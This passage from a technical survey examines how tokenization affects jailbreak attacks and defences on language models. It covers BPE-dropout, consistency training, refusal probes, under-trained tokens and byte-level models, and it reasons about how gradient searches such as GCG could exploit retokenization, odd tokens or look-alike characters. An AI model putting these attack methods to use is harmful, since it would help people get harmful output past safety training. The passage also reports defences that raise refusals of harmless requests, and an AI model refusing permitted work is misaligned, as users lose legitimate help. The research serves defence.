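A defender can also change how a prompt is split into tokens. In 2023, *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* tested this against GCG suffixes, on the theory that a suffix depends on a particular combination of tokens, while a model can still understand ordinary text when its tokens are broken up.

The method, BPE-dropout, randomly skips some of the tokenizer's merges. In the earlier four-word example, skipping the merge of "es" and "t" splits "lowest" into l, o, w, es, t, _. The researchers tried several dropout rates, and 40% worked best for Vicuna and Guanaco, the two models on which they had optimised the suffixes together. Falcon has a different tokenizer. The table shows how often each model's reply contained no refusal phrase.

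| Model | Suffix, normal tokens | Suffix, 40% dropout | Plain request, normal tokens | Plain request, 40% dropout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 7B | 79% | 52% | 6% | 11% |
| Guanaco 7B | 95% | 52% | 31% | 33% |
| Falcon 7B | 70% | 78% | 78% | 73% |

The defence weakened the suffixes considerably on Vicuna and Guanaco, but about half of the attacks still succeeded. Falcon complied with most requests even without a suffix, so neither the suffix nor the defence could make much difference. The researchers also built a suffix meant to survive splitting, but it did no better against the defence than the original, succeeding on 11% of requests for Vicuna and 50% for Guanaco.

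Dropout also made the models less useful. On AlpacaEval, where a judge compares a model's answers to ordinary instructions with a reference model's, Vicuna's win rate fell from 54.4% to 47.6% and Guanaco's from 53.2% to 48.9%. Dropout also lengthens every input, which leaves less room in the context window.

Another problem is that dropout retokenizes the harmful request as well as the suffix. Vicuna's compliance with harmful requests that had no suffix nearly doubled, though from a low level. The researchers concluded that the models were bad at refusing when something disrupted the usual tokens, two years before Geh and colleagues used this weakness in an attack. The 22.8% that Wolf and colleagues later measured on OLMo 2 suggests that the side effect could be serious for a newer model if the defence splits the text finely enough.

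It is hard to control how finely BPE-dropout splits a text. *Stochasticity in Tokenisation Improves Robustness* applied it to one sentence 50,000 times with Llama 3's tokenizer and found that the number of extra splits varied widely at the same dropout rate. The number also depends on the text and on the order of the tokenizer's merges, so a rate that suits Vicuna may be too weak or too strong for a model with another vocabulary.

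### Training on random splits

The 2023 researchers suggested applying BPE-dropout during fine-tuning, so that models would learn to refuse retokenized requests too. In April 2026, *Stochasticity in Tokenisation Improves Robustness* reported tests of this kind of training. The tests did not cover refusals, but used multiple-choice questions about letters, such as which of four words contains the most b's.

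The researchers fine-tuned Llama 3.2 1B on these questions, either with canonical tokens or with random splits. They then ran an adversarial search like Geh and colleagues', but looked for splits that led the model to a wrong answer. After canonical fine-tuning, accuracy was 94% on canonically split questions and 6.1% under attack. Guessing among four options would give about 25%, so the search could steer the model to a wrong answer almost every time. After fine-tuning on uniformly drawn random splits, accuracy under attack was 69.6%. Accuracy on canonically split questions stayed about the same, and running the model took no more compute than before.

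Training on more of the possible splits helped, but drawing them with exactly equal probability made no clear difference. An earlier method, StochasTok, repeatedly divides one token into two, so it can't produce some splits. For example, it can't split "revolution" into "re", "vol" and "ution", because it would first have to produce "revol" or "volution", and neither is in the vocabulary. Models trained with StochasTok did as well as others against a limited search, but worse when the search covered a wider range of splits.

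These results may not carry over to refusals. Questions about letters become easier when the tokens are shorter, since a model that receives "b", "a", "b", "y" can count the b's directly. The model trained on the most thoroughly split questions scored six points higher on random splits than on canonical tokens. But recognising a harmful request depends on the meaning of whole words, which is harder to read when the words are split.

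Random splits hurt performance on ordinary text more when they were used in pretraining. The researchers trained a model with 50 million parameters from scratch and measured its perplexity, which is the exponential of the average loss per token and is lower when a model predicts text better. On ordinary text, perplexity rose from 29.8 with canonical training to 53.1 with the stronger level of random splitting. Accuracy on a set of school science questions fell from 37.8% to 33.0%. On text with many extra splits, however, perplexity fell from 474.7 to 30.3.

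### Consistency training

Later in 2026, Wolf and colleagues trained models specifically to treat a prompt the same way however it is split. They use two copies of a chat model, a reference and a student. The reference stays fixed and receives the prompt in canonical tokens. The student receives the same prompt in non-canonical tokens, and training penalises it for behaving differently from the reference. The method needs no correct answers or refusal labels, because the student only has to match the original model's behaviour.

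The main version compares the probabilities that the two copies give to each possible next token while reading the same reply:

d = Σ p(v) · log(p(v) / q(v))

Here p is the reference's probability for token v and q is the student's, and the program adds up d over all positions in the reply. Suppose the reference assigns a probability of 90% to a token that begins a refusal and 10% to one that begins a compliant answer. If the student assigns 50% to each, d is 0.9 × log 1.8 + 0.1 × log 0.2, or about 0.37. If their probabilities match, d is zero.

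For each prompt, the program draws eight random splits and keeps the two with the largest differences, d₁ and d₂. It also measures the difference on the canonical tokens, d₀, to keep the student's normal behaviour in place. The loss is the average of the three:

L = (d₀ + d₁ + d₂) / 3

Choosing the two worst splits saves computing time, but training on all eight gave about the same protection.

Other versions of the method compare the copies' internal activations instead of their output probabilities, either only at the end of the prompt or also throughout the reply.

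### Why only the prompt should change

Wolf and colleagues retokenize the prompt but never the reply, and they prove two results that support this choice. If training also splits the reply at random, the model has to predict the split as well as the words. No model can predict a random split reliably, so the lowest possible loss rises by the split's entropy. If every word of a reply had two equally likely splits, even a perfect model's loss would rise by log 2, or 0.69, per word. This helps explain why random splits raised perplexity so much in the April pretraining experiment, where the model had to predict them.

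When only the prompt changes, the average loss is

H(X | Z) + A + B

where Z is the text of the prompt and X is the text of the reply. H(X | Z) is the uncertainty about the reply that remains for anyone who has read the prompt. A measures how far the model's probabilities for different replies are from the true ones, given the split it received. B measures how much probability it wastes on non-canonical ways of writing the reply. Neither A nor B can be negative, and both are zero for an ideal model that reads every split correctly and writes in canonical tokens.

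The lowest possible loss is therefore H(X | Z), the same as in ordinary training. The random split does not change this minimum because the program chooses the split from the prompt alone, so the split adds no information about the reply.

At a high rate of splitting, training on retokenized replies protected OLMo 2 7B about as well as consistency training, but 42% of the tokens the model then produced were non-canonical. Training that retokenized only the prompt kept that share below 0.1%.

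However, the proof applies to the best model that training could reach in principle, so it doesn't guarantee that a short round of fine-tuning will preserve a real model's other abilities.

### Results on OLMo 2

Wolf and colleagues fine-tuned OLMo 2 7B on a mixture of harmless instructions and harmful requests from AdvBench, then ran a new search against each trained model on 200 other AdvBench requests. A separate model, called a guard classifier, labelled the replies as safe or unsafe.

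| Training | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 40.0% |
| Copying the original model, canonical tokens only | 32.5% |
| Consistency training, harmless prompts only | 31.5% |
| StochasTok on prompts and replies, shallow splits | 20.5% |
| Consistency training, shallow splits | 16.5% |
| Consistency training, deep splits | 2.0% |
| Fine-tuning on written answers and refusals, deep splits | 2.0% |

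Consistency training on deep splits, which made the prompts 3.62 times as long in tokens on average, reduced the attack's success rate from 40.0% to 2.0%. After training on shallow splits, which made them 1.28 times as long, the attack still succeeded on 16.5% of requests. A search can find much deeper splits than the shallow ones, so training probably needs to include deep splits.

The harmful requests in the training data were just as necessary. A model trained only on harmless prompts became better at processing retokenized text, including harmful text. Its internal activations for retokenized harmful requests moved about three-quarters of the way towards those for the canonical versions. But the attack succeeded on 31.5% of requests, so better processing did little to restore refusal. A model trained only on harmful requests refused 46.5% of ordinary instructions.

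The absolute rates are less certain than the differences between rows. When a person checked 56 replies that the classifier had labelled unsafe, only 39 actually complied with a harmful request. Wolf and colleagues also lowered their figure for the untrained model from 56.5% to 40.0% after finding errors in how their test program formatted conversations.

The protection was weaker for unfamiliar kinds of requests. In a similar experiment with Llama 3.2 3B, where the researchers sampled several replies to each request, training reduced the attack success rate on AdvBench from 39.4% to 2.2%. On WildJailbreak, a set of harmful requests not used in training, the rate fell only from 32.4% to 16.1%.

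Extra splits did not make up for a lack of different prompts. With an eighth as many prompts, the rate on AdvBench was 6.0%, and it rose to 20.6% when the researchers also drew eight times as many splits of each remaining prompt. A developer would need a broad collection of harmful requests, even though they can easily generate unlimited splits of each.

### What happens to the refusal signal

To see why retokenization works, Wolf and colleagues used probes, simple classifiers that take a model's activations as input. One probe distinguishes harmful prompts from harmless ones by the signal that precedes a refusal. Another identifies which of six topics, such as fraud or weapons, a harmful request concerns. They trained both on OLMo 2 7B with canonical tokens, then applied them unchanged to 63 other harmful requests.

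| Tokens | Refusal probe correct | Topic probe correct |
|---|---|---|
| Canonical | 100% | 76.2% |
| Random splits of the same depth as the attack | 60.3% | 57.1% |
| Splits found by the search | 31.7% | 58.7% |

Always guessing the most common topic would be correct 35% of the time. Random splitting made both signals harder to read. The search then halved the refusal probe's accuracy again but didn't weaken the topic signal further. An attacker needs to weaken the refusal signal while preserving the topic signal, because a model that can't identify the topic can't give a useful answer.

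The attacked model's refusal mechanism still works. Wolf and colleagues took 80 retokenized requests that had produced unsafe replies and added a refusal direction to the model's activations, computed much as Ball and colleagues did in their study of suffixes. The model then refused 78.7% of the requests, and only 5.0% of its replies were unsafe. When they added a random direction of the same size instead, 92.5% of the replies were unsafe. Retokenization therefore seems to keep the refusal signal from appearing, without changing how the model would respond to it.

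Adding the direction permanently would not be a good defence. In tests that the researchers ran before correcting their program, it also made the model refuse 55% of harmless prompts.

After consistency training on outputs, the original refusal probe was correct on 92.1% of attacked requests, even though the attacker had searched for new splits against the trained model. After training on activations at the end of the prompt, it was correct on 98.4%. Training on harmless prompts alone left its accuracy at 33.3%. The probe wasn't fitted to the trained models, so its success shows that the refusal signal survived in its original form. These measurements come from one model, and they don't show whether suffix attacks suppress the signal in the same way.

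### The price in accuracy and the effect on other attacks

Wolf and colleagues repeated the training on Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 3 4B. They also attacked every model with BEAST, which adds an ordinary suffix of 40 tokens and doesn't retokenize the request. The last two columns show accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, and GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The OLMo 2 attack results come from a separate set of runs, so they differ slightly from those above.

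| Model and what training compares | Retokenization success | BEAST success | MMLU | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Llama 3.2 3B**, untrained | 32.0% | 41.0% | 57.5% | 75.9% |
| Outputs | 0.5% | 22.5% | 55.1% | 68.4% |
| Activations at the end of the prompt | 1.5% | 17.0% | 28.2% | 73.5% |
| Activations there and along the reply | 0.5% | 29.5% | 57.0% | 73.5% |
| **Gemma 3 4B**, untrained | 38.5% | 46.5% | 53.2% | 74.5% |
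| Outputs | 9.5% | 73.5% | 42.8% | 65.3% |
| Activations at the end of the prompt | 4.0% | 24.5% | 43.7% | 20.4% |
| Activations there and along the reply | 9.5% | 76.0% | 52.1% | 66.8% |
| **OLMo 2 7B**, untrained | 40.0% | 65.5% | 59.7% | 82.3% |
| Outputs | 2.8% | 81.6% | 55.8% | 79.0% |
| Activations at the end of the prompt | 3.2% | 45.5% | 55.5% | 77.6% |
| Activations there and along the reply | 4.0% | 74.5% | 58.5% | 77.8% |

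All three versions of the training protected every model against retokenization, but two of them made BEAST more successful against Gemma 3 and OLMo 2. Training on outputs raised BEAST's success rate against Gemma 3 from 46.5% to 73.5%. Learning to find meaning in text split in unusual ways may have made these models more responsive to gibberish, but that can't be the whole explanation, because the same training made Llama 3.2 more resistant.

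Training on activations at the end of the prompt was the only approach that reduced BEAST's success on all three models, but it sometimes made them much worse at other tasks. Llama 3.2's score on MMLU fell to 28.2%, barely above the 25% expected from guessing, and Gemma 3 lost most of its ability to solve the mathematics problems.

The trained Gemma 3 also answered 41% of the BEAST prompts with degenerate text, such as one word repeated over and over. Wolf and colleagues reasonably don't count these replies as successful attacks, since the model hasn't complied, but it hasn't learned to refuse the prompts either. If they had kept the classifier's labels for these replies, the success rate would have been 64.0% instead of 24.5%.

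The side effects were smaller on OLMo 2. Training that compared outputs lowered scores by three to five percentage points on MMLU, GSM8K and IFEval, a test of following instructions, and the model refused harmless but suspicious-sounding requests about as often as before (6.8%, compared with 6.5%). Fine-tuning on written answers and refusals stopped retokenization attacks equally well, but it lowered scores by 5.8 points on MMLU, 12.8 on GSM8K and 18.5 on IFEval. Llama 3.2 became more cautious after consistency training. When the training compared outputs, its refusal rate for such harmless requests rose from 6% to 19%.

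This is a poor trade-off for a service that accepts only text. The service's tokenizer already blocks retokenization without reducing accuracy, but it doesn't block adversarial suffixes, which arrive as ordinary text, and some versions of the training make them more effective. The training would help such a service mainly when people misspell harmful requests. On requests with eight random character changes, training on outputs reduced OLMo 2's rate of unsafe replies from 19.5% to zero, although the training data contained no misspellings. It helped much less against Charmer, an attack that selects character changes instead of making them at random, and whose success rate on OLMo 2 fell only from 50.0% to 41.6%.

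## Byte fallback, under-trained tokens and models that read bytes

Some tokens in the vocabulary that an attacker searches hold only part of a character, and others appeared so rarely in training that the model barely learned them. A model that reads bytes avoids most of these tokens because it has a very small vocabulary, but that doesn't make it safe from a search.

### One character in two designs

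UTF-8, the standard way of storing text, gives each character a code of one to four bytes. Unaccented Latin letters, digits and common punctuation belong to ASCII, a set of 128 characters that take one byte each. In a longer code, the first byte shows how many bytes follow. Programmers write each byte as two hexadecimal digits, from 00 to FF, so they write the three-byte code for the Devanagari letter अ as E0 A4 85.

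Thirteen of the 256 byte values never occur in valid UTF-8. C0 and C1 could only begin a two-byte code for a character that already has a one-byte code. F5 to FF would begin codes beyond the end of Unicode, the international list of characters.

A byte-level tokenizer merges bytes without regard to where characters begin and end. *UTF-8 Plumbing* (Firestone, Ugare and colleagues, 2025) shows that the tokenizer of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 splits अ into two tokens, E0 A4 and 85. The first is useful because 64 characters begin with those two bytes, but it isn't a complete character.

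Their longer example is अग्निमीळे, the opening of the *Rigveda*. Its nine characters become twelve tokens, and five of the characters are split between tokens. Two tokens contain a whole character plus the first two bytes of the next, and only two consist entirely of complete characters. Meister's test suite measures all of this. By her definitions, the example has a character split rate of 56% (five in nine), and 17% of its tokens are complete (two in twelve).

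A byte-fallback tokenizer never puts a whole character and part of another in the same token. It keeps the letter अ whole if its vocabulary contains it, and otherwise splits it into three single-byte tokens, E0, A4 and 85. Gemma 3 splits ꙮ, a letter known from a single fifteenth-century manuscript, into EA, 99 and AE.

Firestone and colleagues classify OpenAI's models since GPT-2, Qwen, Llama 3 and OLMo 2 as byte-level. Llama 1 and 2, Mistral and the first three generations of Gemma use byte fallback. Meta therefore changed its tokenizer's design when it quadrupled the vocabulary for Llama 3, which adds another difference from Llama 2 that could affect an attack. Firestone and colleagues knew of no experiment that compared the two designs with everything else equal.

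### Broken characters in a token search

Only someone who can send token numbers to a model can use incomplete tokens freely, because text cannot contain half a character. When software decodes an invalid sequence of bytes, it usually inserts a replacement character (�) in place of the invalid part. Tokenizing the resulting text gives different tokens from the ones the search chose, so the candidate fails the round-trip test described earlier.

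An incomplete token passes the test only if its neighbours complete the character. GCG changes one token at a time, so it can't easily produce such a sequence. Starting from a row of exclamation marks, it would have to put E0 A4 in one position and 85 in the next, but the prompt would fail the test after the first swap. Most incomplete tokens are therefore a nuisance to an attacker who sends text, because they take up places on the shortlist and the program has to throw away the resulting candidates.

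Byte fallback limits this waste, because only the 256 single-byte tokens can hold part of a character. They make up 0.8% of Llama 2's vocabulary and 0.1% of Gemma's. Of the 256, 128 duplicate ASCII characters that normally have their own tokens, and 13 can't occur in valid text. An attacker can produce the other 115 by typing, but only with a character that the vocabulary lacks. A byte-level vocabulary can contain many more incomplete tokens, because any merge may stop in the middle of a character.

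An attacker can also build unusual combinations by hand. Jang and colleagues (2024) studied pairs of incomplete tokens that together spell valid text but seldom occur side by side. Firestone and colleagues say these pairs allow attacks similar to those that use under-trained tokens. Each token in a pair may be common in other combinations, so an audit that checks tokens one by one could miss the problem. Byte fallback allows far fewer such pairs, because UTF-8 has only 1,920 two-byte codes and the tokenizer splits a character into bytes only if the vocabulary lacks it.

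### How tokens end up under-trained

Developers often train the tokenizer on one collection of text and the model on another. A string that is common in the first collection and rare in the second gets a token that hardly ever appears in the model's training data. One example is " SolidGoldMagikarp", a token in GPT-2's vocabulary. *Fishing for Magikarp* (Land and Bartolo, 2024) confirmed that it is under-trained in GPT-J and Phi-2, which use GPT-2's vocabulary but were trained on other text. The paper did not confirm this for GPT-2 itself.

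BPE also keeps the shorter pieces of a long token in the vocabulary, even if they almost never appear separately. GPT-2, for example, has a token for " TheNitromeFan" and another for " TheNitrome". A single document can be enough to create a token. Land and Bartolo traced several Swiss German tokens in the vocabulary of StarCoder2, a coding model, to one file of solutions to a word game.

Their method for finding such tokens relies on the embeddings. In most models, a token's input embedding gets a training signal only when the token appears in the text. Otherwise it stays at its small initial value, or shrinks towards zero if the developer uses weight decay, which slightly reduces unused weights at each step. An unusually short embedding therefore suggests that the token is under-trained.

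This doesn't work for models that use one table of embeddings for both input and output, because training adjusts the output embedding of every token at every step. But tokens that are never the right prediction all move in a similar direction. Land and Bartolo average the embeddings of tokens known to be unused, which gives a vector u, and calculate

distance = 1 − (E · u) / (|E| |u|)

for every other token's embedding E. A token at a distance close to 0 points the same way as the unused ones and is probably under-trained too.

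The researchers then prompted each model to repeat each of the most suspicious 2% of tokens in its vocabulary. They counted a token as confirmed if the model always gave it a probability below 1%. On one version of OLMo, they also tested the whole vocabulary and confirmed 191 tokens. Testing just the top 2% confirmed 175 of these, so it missed only 16.

| Model | Vocabulary size | Tokens tested | Confirmed | Share of vocabulary |
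|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 32,000 | 639 | 20 | 0.06% |
| Pythia 6.7B | 50,277 | 993 | 14 | 0.03% |
| GPT-2 XL | 50,257 | 999 | 67 | 0.13% |
| GPT-J 6B | 50,400 | 999 | 200 | 0.40% |
| Llama 3 8B | 128,256 | 2,540 | 556 | 0.43% |
| Qwen1.5 32B | 151,646 | 2,966 | 2,450 | 1.62% |
| Command R+ | 255,029 | 5,012 | 75 | 0.03% |
| Gemma 2B | 256,000 | 5,117 | 3,161 | 1.23% |
| Gemma 7B | 256,000 | 5,117 | 800 | 0.31% |

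Larger vocabularies tend to have more under-trained tokens, but Command R+ has fewer than GPT-J despite a vocabulary five times as large. Land and Bartolo think that, apart from vocabulary size, the match between the tokenizer's training text and the model's matters most. Pythia, whose tokenizer was trained on the same collection of text as the model, has very few under-trained tokens. The two Gemma models share a tokenizer, yet their counts differ by a factor of four, so the count also depends on how the model was trained and how well it performs on the repetition test. Qwen1.5 probably has more under-trained tokens than the test found, since 83% of the tested tokens failed and the test covered only 2% of the vocabulary.

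The audit left out incomplete tokens, because a text prompt can't ask a model to repeat half a character.

### How often models have seen each byte

A tokenizer uses many single-byte tokens only when no larger token fits, so they could be under-trained. In November 2026, Zhang and colleagues estimated how much training they get. They tokenized 540 megabytes of public text in 33 languages and weighted the results by several guesses at a developer's mixture of training data. With Qwen3.8's tokenizer, the bytes from 80 to FF, which appear only when the tokenizer splits a character, made up 0.15% to 0.27% of all tokens in mixtures of mostly major languages.

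Qwen3.8's developers haven't disclosed how much text they used. If it was the 36 trillion tokens reported for Qwen3, even that small share means the median valid byte in this range appeared about 700 million times.

The embeddings support this estimate. The 243 spare rows in Qwen3.8-27B's table have a median length of 0.23, compared with 0.93 for ordinary tokens. In this model and three others, the 13 impossible bytes looked untrained and all the other high bytes looked well trained, including three that never occurred in the 540 megabytes. However, embedding length is an unreliable measure of how often a byte appeared in a model's training data. Estimates based on length agreed with the text-based estimate to within a factor of four for Qwen3.8-27B and about 12% for MiniMax-M3.1-Flash, but were too low by a factor of 50 or more for the other two models.

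An attacker who sends text can't use single bytes as untrained tokens, because the untrained bytes are the ones that valid text can't contain. Unusual combinations of bytes may still work, however. Qwen3.8 saw the high bytes mostly as pieces of rare characters, so even a byte that appeared hundreds of millions of times in training may be placed next to bytes that it almost never appeared beside.

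### Would a gradient attack choose under-trained tokens?

Land and Bartolo warn that attackers could use under-trained tokens to get around a model's guardrails. They cite Geiping and colleagues (2024) for this and didn't test it themselves, but they did test whether models can repeat such tokens. OpenAI's models older than GPT-4o failed on many of them, either writing something else and then being unable to tell the difference, or getting stuck in repetition. One token in GPT-4o's vocabulary seemed to make the model end its reply. A model that breaks down like this hasn't complied with a harmful request, but a judge that only looks for refusal phrases would count garbled text as a successful attack.

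GCG's formula suggests that it would usually skip these tokens. It ranks candidates by E_v · ∇L, so a very short embedding scores near zero whatever its direction. With a gradient of length 1, an embedding of length 0.05 that points exactly downhill scores −0.05, while an ordinary embedding of length 0.9 at 60 degrees to the downhill direction scores −0.45. For Llama 3, the shortlist contains the 256 tokens with the most negative scores out of 128,256, so tokens that score near zero should seldom be on it.

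The prediction is different for models such as Gemma, which use one embedding table for both input and output. Their under-trained tokens have embeddings that point in similar directions, so they should get similar scores. Few of them would make the shortlist at most positions, but they could fill it where the gradient indicates that moving in their shared direction would lower the loss. Gemma 2B has 3,161 confirmed under-trained tokens, and the shortlist has only 256 places. If they filled it, GCG would spend much of a batch testing nearly identical swaps.

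A random search doesn't have either bias. Under-trained tokens make up 0.43% of Llama 3 8B's vocabulary, so a batch of 512 random swaps would contain about two of them. The search would keep one if it lowered the loss more than any other swap in the batch.

Under-trained tokens may be useful in optimised attacks. Land and Bartolo noticed that several of Llama 2's under-trained tokens had already appeared in work by Geiping and colleagues on steering model outputs. To test this, researchers could count the under-trained tokens in finished suffixes. Three hundred suffixes of 20 tokens for Llama 3 8B would contain about 26 by chance. If the count were much higher, researchers could replace those tokens with ordinary ones and see whether the attacks still worked.

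### Models that read bytes

A developer could avoid under-trained tokens by training a model to read bytes. The main obstacle is the extra computation, because English text has roughly four times as many bytes as tokens. *Byte Latent Transformer* (Pagnoni, Pasunuru and colleagues, 2024) reduces this computation by grouping bytes into patches. A small model predicts each next byte, and a new patch begins wherever the prediction is very uncertain. A small encoder turns each patch into a vector, the large main model processes these vectors, and a small decoder turns the results back into bytes. Any group of bytes can form a patch, so there is no fixed vocabulary of patches.

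They compared an 8B version of this model, BLT, with a model trained on the same data using Llama 3's tokenizer. They tested both on HellaSwag, in which a model picks the most plausible continuation of a text, with and without random changes to the text. The last column shows results for Llama 3.1 8B, which was trained on about 16 times as much data.

| Disturbance | Llama 3 tokenizer | BLT | Llama 3.1 |
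|---|---|---|---|
| None | 79.1% | 80.6% | 80.7% |
| Capitals separated by spaces | 45.6% | 57.9% | 61.3% |
| 10% of characters removed | 53.8% | 58.2% | 57.3% |
| Random capitals | 55.3% | 65.7% | 65.0% |
| 20% of characters repeated | 57.0% | 66.6% | 61.5% |
| All capitals | 72.9% | 77.3% | 76.5% |
| Average of the five | 56.9% | 65.1% | 64.3% |

BLT averaged about eight points higher on noisy text than the model trained on the same data. (The paper gives BLT's average as 64.3%, but its five results average 65.1%, which fits the reported eight-point gain.) Llama 3.1 scored almost as high as BLT, however, so a model with an ordinary tokenizer can apparently learn to handle most of this noise from more data.

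Zheng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Proxy Compression for Language Modeling*, found a similar advantage in programming. They trained 7B models on code and tested them on problems altered in ways that preserve their meaning, such as different indentation or function names. For each type of change, they wrote five variants of a problem and counted the worst result. By this measure the byte model solved 18.7% of problems and the token model 14.9%. On unchanged problems the token model did better, solving 32.9% to the byte model's 26.2%.

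The token model was more accurate on clean problems partly because the same amount of computing covers more text as tokens than as bytes. Zheng and colleagues also trained a model on 90% tokens and 10% bytes, then tested it on bytes alone. It solved 32.9% of the clean problems and 19.1% under the worst variant, so a model that reads bytes doesn't have to be less accurate on clean input.

Converted models did less well. Bao, Leng and colleagues (2026), in *Distilling Token-Trained Models into Byte-Level Models*, turned two token models into byte models and repeated the HellaSwag noise test. They scored robustness as the share of a model's advantage over guessing that survives the noise:

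robustness = 100 × (accuracy with noise − 25%) / (accuracy without noise − 25%)

The score fell from 68.3 to 53.4 for Qwen3 4B and from 59.7 to 55.4 for Llama 3.2 3B. These models learn where to split the bytes into groups, and Bao and colleagues found that they had learned to split just before a space. When noise adds spaces between letters, a model that relies on this rule puts each letter in its own group. A model that reads bytes can therefore still be fragile if it groups them badly.

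Fine-tuning on noisy text helped more than converting the model to read bytes. After fine-tuning on the perturbed questions, the original Llama 3.2 3B scored 68.7, and two partly converted versions scored 69.0 and 69.9. On capitals separated by spaces, however, the original model still scored only 47%, compared with about 56% for the byte versions.

### Random noise and optimised attacks

A noise test measures how a model handles typical disturbances, but an attacker looks for the most damaging one. Suppose one suffix in 100,000 makes a model comply. A test with 1,000 random suffixes would have a 1% chance of finding one. An attacker who tried 256,000 random suffixes, the number of evaluations in a standard GCG run, would have a 92% chance, even without using gradients or learning from failures. Counting the worst of five variants, as Zheng and colleagues did, makes a test stricter, but it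 still covers only five variants chosen in advance, while an attacker can keep searching.

In experiments by Wolf and colleagues, training stopped OLMo 2 from giving unsafe replies to prompts with random misspellings, but only slightly weakened an attack that selected the misspellings.

The noise tests also check only whether a model can still answer harmless questions when the text is disturbed, so they don't show whether it would still refuse a harmful request in a jailbreak. A model that reads disturbed text well may just be better at understanding disguised harmful requests.

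Gradient-guided search can also work on small units. HotFlip, the 2017 attack described earlier, fooled a classifier that read single characters. GCG would need little change to work on a model that reads one byte per step, since its gradient table would just have 256 columns, with far fewer swaps to test at each position.

In some ways a byte model would make the attacker's job easier. It has no tokenizer merges, so any valid text reaches it as exactly the bytes that the search chose. Because all such models share the same 256 symbols, an attacker could also add up gradient tables from different developers' models, which GCG can't do when the tokenizers differ. Look-alike characters would remain available, because the Latin "a" is the byte 61 and the Cyrillic "а" is the two bytes D0 B0.

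BLT would be harder to attack with gradients. Besides an embedding for each byte, it looks up embeddings for the sequences of three to eight bytes ending at that byte. Changing one byte in the middle of a text changes 33 of these sequences and may also move the patch boundaries. Gradients don't capture these discrete changes, so the estimated benefit of a swap would often be wrong. But GCG compensates for poor estimates by computing the actual loss for its candidates, and random search doesn't use estimates. An attack that relied only on gradients could therefore fail even if BLT isn't robust.

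### What conversion costs

Training a large model from scratch on bytes takes a lot of compute, so several groups have converted existing token models instead. Pagnoni and colleagues started from Llama 3.1 8B, kept its main part and trained new byte components around it. Bao and colleagues first trained a byte encoder to imitate the original model's token embeddings. They then trained the model to match the original's predictions, and finally replaced its token output with byte output.

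Zhang, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *One Byte, One Token*, used the most direct method. Qwen3.8-27B's vocabulary already includes a token for each byte, so they deleted nearly all the other tokens, which cut the vocabulary from 248,320 rows to 384 and removed about 2.5 billion parameters. They then continued training on bytes, without patches. The table shows scores on general knowledge tests before and after each conversion. The last row uses MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU.

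| Original model | Further training | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 220 billion tokens of text | 66.3% | 63.7% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 125 billion bytes | 56.0% | 51.8% |
| Qwen3 4B | 125 billion bytes | 73.0% | 68.5% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 7 billion bytes | 79.4% | 78.1% |

The knowledge scores understate some of the losses. The converted Llama 3.1 fell from 83.4% to 66.6% on a set of easy science questions. Qwen3.8-27B's mathematics and coding scores stayed within the margin of error when it answered without reasoning first, but it lost about five points on a Chinese exam and four to six on following instructions. It improved at spelling tasks, such as inserting or swapping letters, and its average on an English test of these tasks rose from 75.2% to 84.0%.

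The 27B conversion took eight H200 processors about a week, or 1,430 processor-hours, and generating the training data took at least another 760. This is little compute compared with training a 27B model from scratch. The bigger drawback is that the converted model is slower to run. Without patches, it needs a separate step for every byte, so on the same hardware it writes Chinese at about a quarter of the original speed. It also takes 6.5 times as long to read a 64-kilobyte prompt. And because it can now produce invalid sequences of bytes, Zhang and colleagues had to add a filter that blocks any byte that would break a character.

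A developer who converted a model for safety would also have to check that it still refuses harmful requests, because further training can weaken refusals even when knowledge, reasoning and similar abilities survive. The main benchmarks in the two 2026 conversion studies cover those abilities but not refusals.

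## Tokens per word in different scripts

Models with an ordinary tokenizer also read bytes when their vocabulary has few tokens for a script. The number of tokens per word, called fertility, then rises steeply. If a model's refusals depend on familiar tokens, a harmful request might succeed in one language and fail in another partly because of how the tokenizer splits it.

### Measured fertility

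The table combines two sets of measurements. *The African Language Tax* (Somide, 2026) ran eleven tokenizers on the same sentences in English and 19 African languages, and the table shows its results for o200k, GPT-4o's tokenizer. *Efficiency Measured in English* (Pramod, 2026) tested TinyLlama, a small model that uses Llama 2's tokenizer, on machine-translated sentences in eleven scripts. The last column shows how many words of ordinary text fit into 20 tokens, the usual length of a GCG suffix.

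| Tokenizer | Language or script | Tokens per word | Words in 20 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| o200k | English | 1.22 | 16.4 |
| o200k | Hausa (Latin script) | 1.64 | 12.2 |
| o200k | Zulu (Latin script) | 2.75 | 7.3 |
| o200k | Amharic (Ethiopic script) | 8.97 | 2.2 |
| o200k | N'Ko | 10.87 | 1.8 |
| TinyLlama | Latin script | 1.34 | 14.9 |
| TinyLlama | Devanagari | 6.67 | 3.0 |
| TinyLlama | Odia | 18.02 | 1.1 |
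| TinyLlama | Kannada | 22.60 | 0.9 |

The script often affects the number of tokens per word more than the language does. Somide treats N'Ko as a second script for Bambara, a West African language that takes only 2.41 tokens per word in Latin letters.

TinyLlama's vocabulary contains no Odia characters, so the tokenizer falls back on bytes. Single bytes make up 93.6% of the tokens it produces for Odia, and they carry no lexical content. The rest are spaces, digits and punctuation. The vocabulary includes 2% of Kannada's characters, but Kannada still takes more tokens per word than Odia because its words are longer (about 25 bytes, compared with 18). TinyLlama's context window of 2,048 tokens holds about 1,528 words of English but only 91 of Kannada.

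A large vocabulary reduces the number of tokens per word in a script only if the developer gives some of the vocabulary to that script. The tokenizers of GPT-4o and Llama 4 both have about 200,000 entries, but Amharic takes 8.97 tokens per word with GPT-4o's tokenizer and 3.74 with Llama 4's.

### Scripts without spaces between words

Counting tokens per word requires knowing where words end. Chinese, Japanese, Thai, Khmer, Lao and Burmese don't put spaces between words, so a program that splits at spaces would treat a whole phrase as one word. If a Thai phrase of ten words took 15 tokens, its fertility would appear to be 15 instead of 1.5. Researchers can use another program to split the text into words first, but the result then depends on where that program splits it. *Beyond Fertility* (Nayeem, Alqahtani and colleagues, 2025) reports between 1.82 and 2.40 tokens per word for Chinese,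 depending on the tokenizer and the kind of text.

*Tokka-Bench* therefore measures tokens per character, or per syllable for Tibetan, which marks the end of each syllable. It finds 0.37 tokens per character for Thai with Gemma 3 and 0.67 for Chinese with Kimi K2. These figures are useful for comparing tokenizers on one language but not for comparing languages, because a Chinese character carries much more meaning than a Thai or Latin letter.

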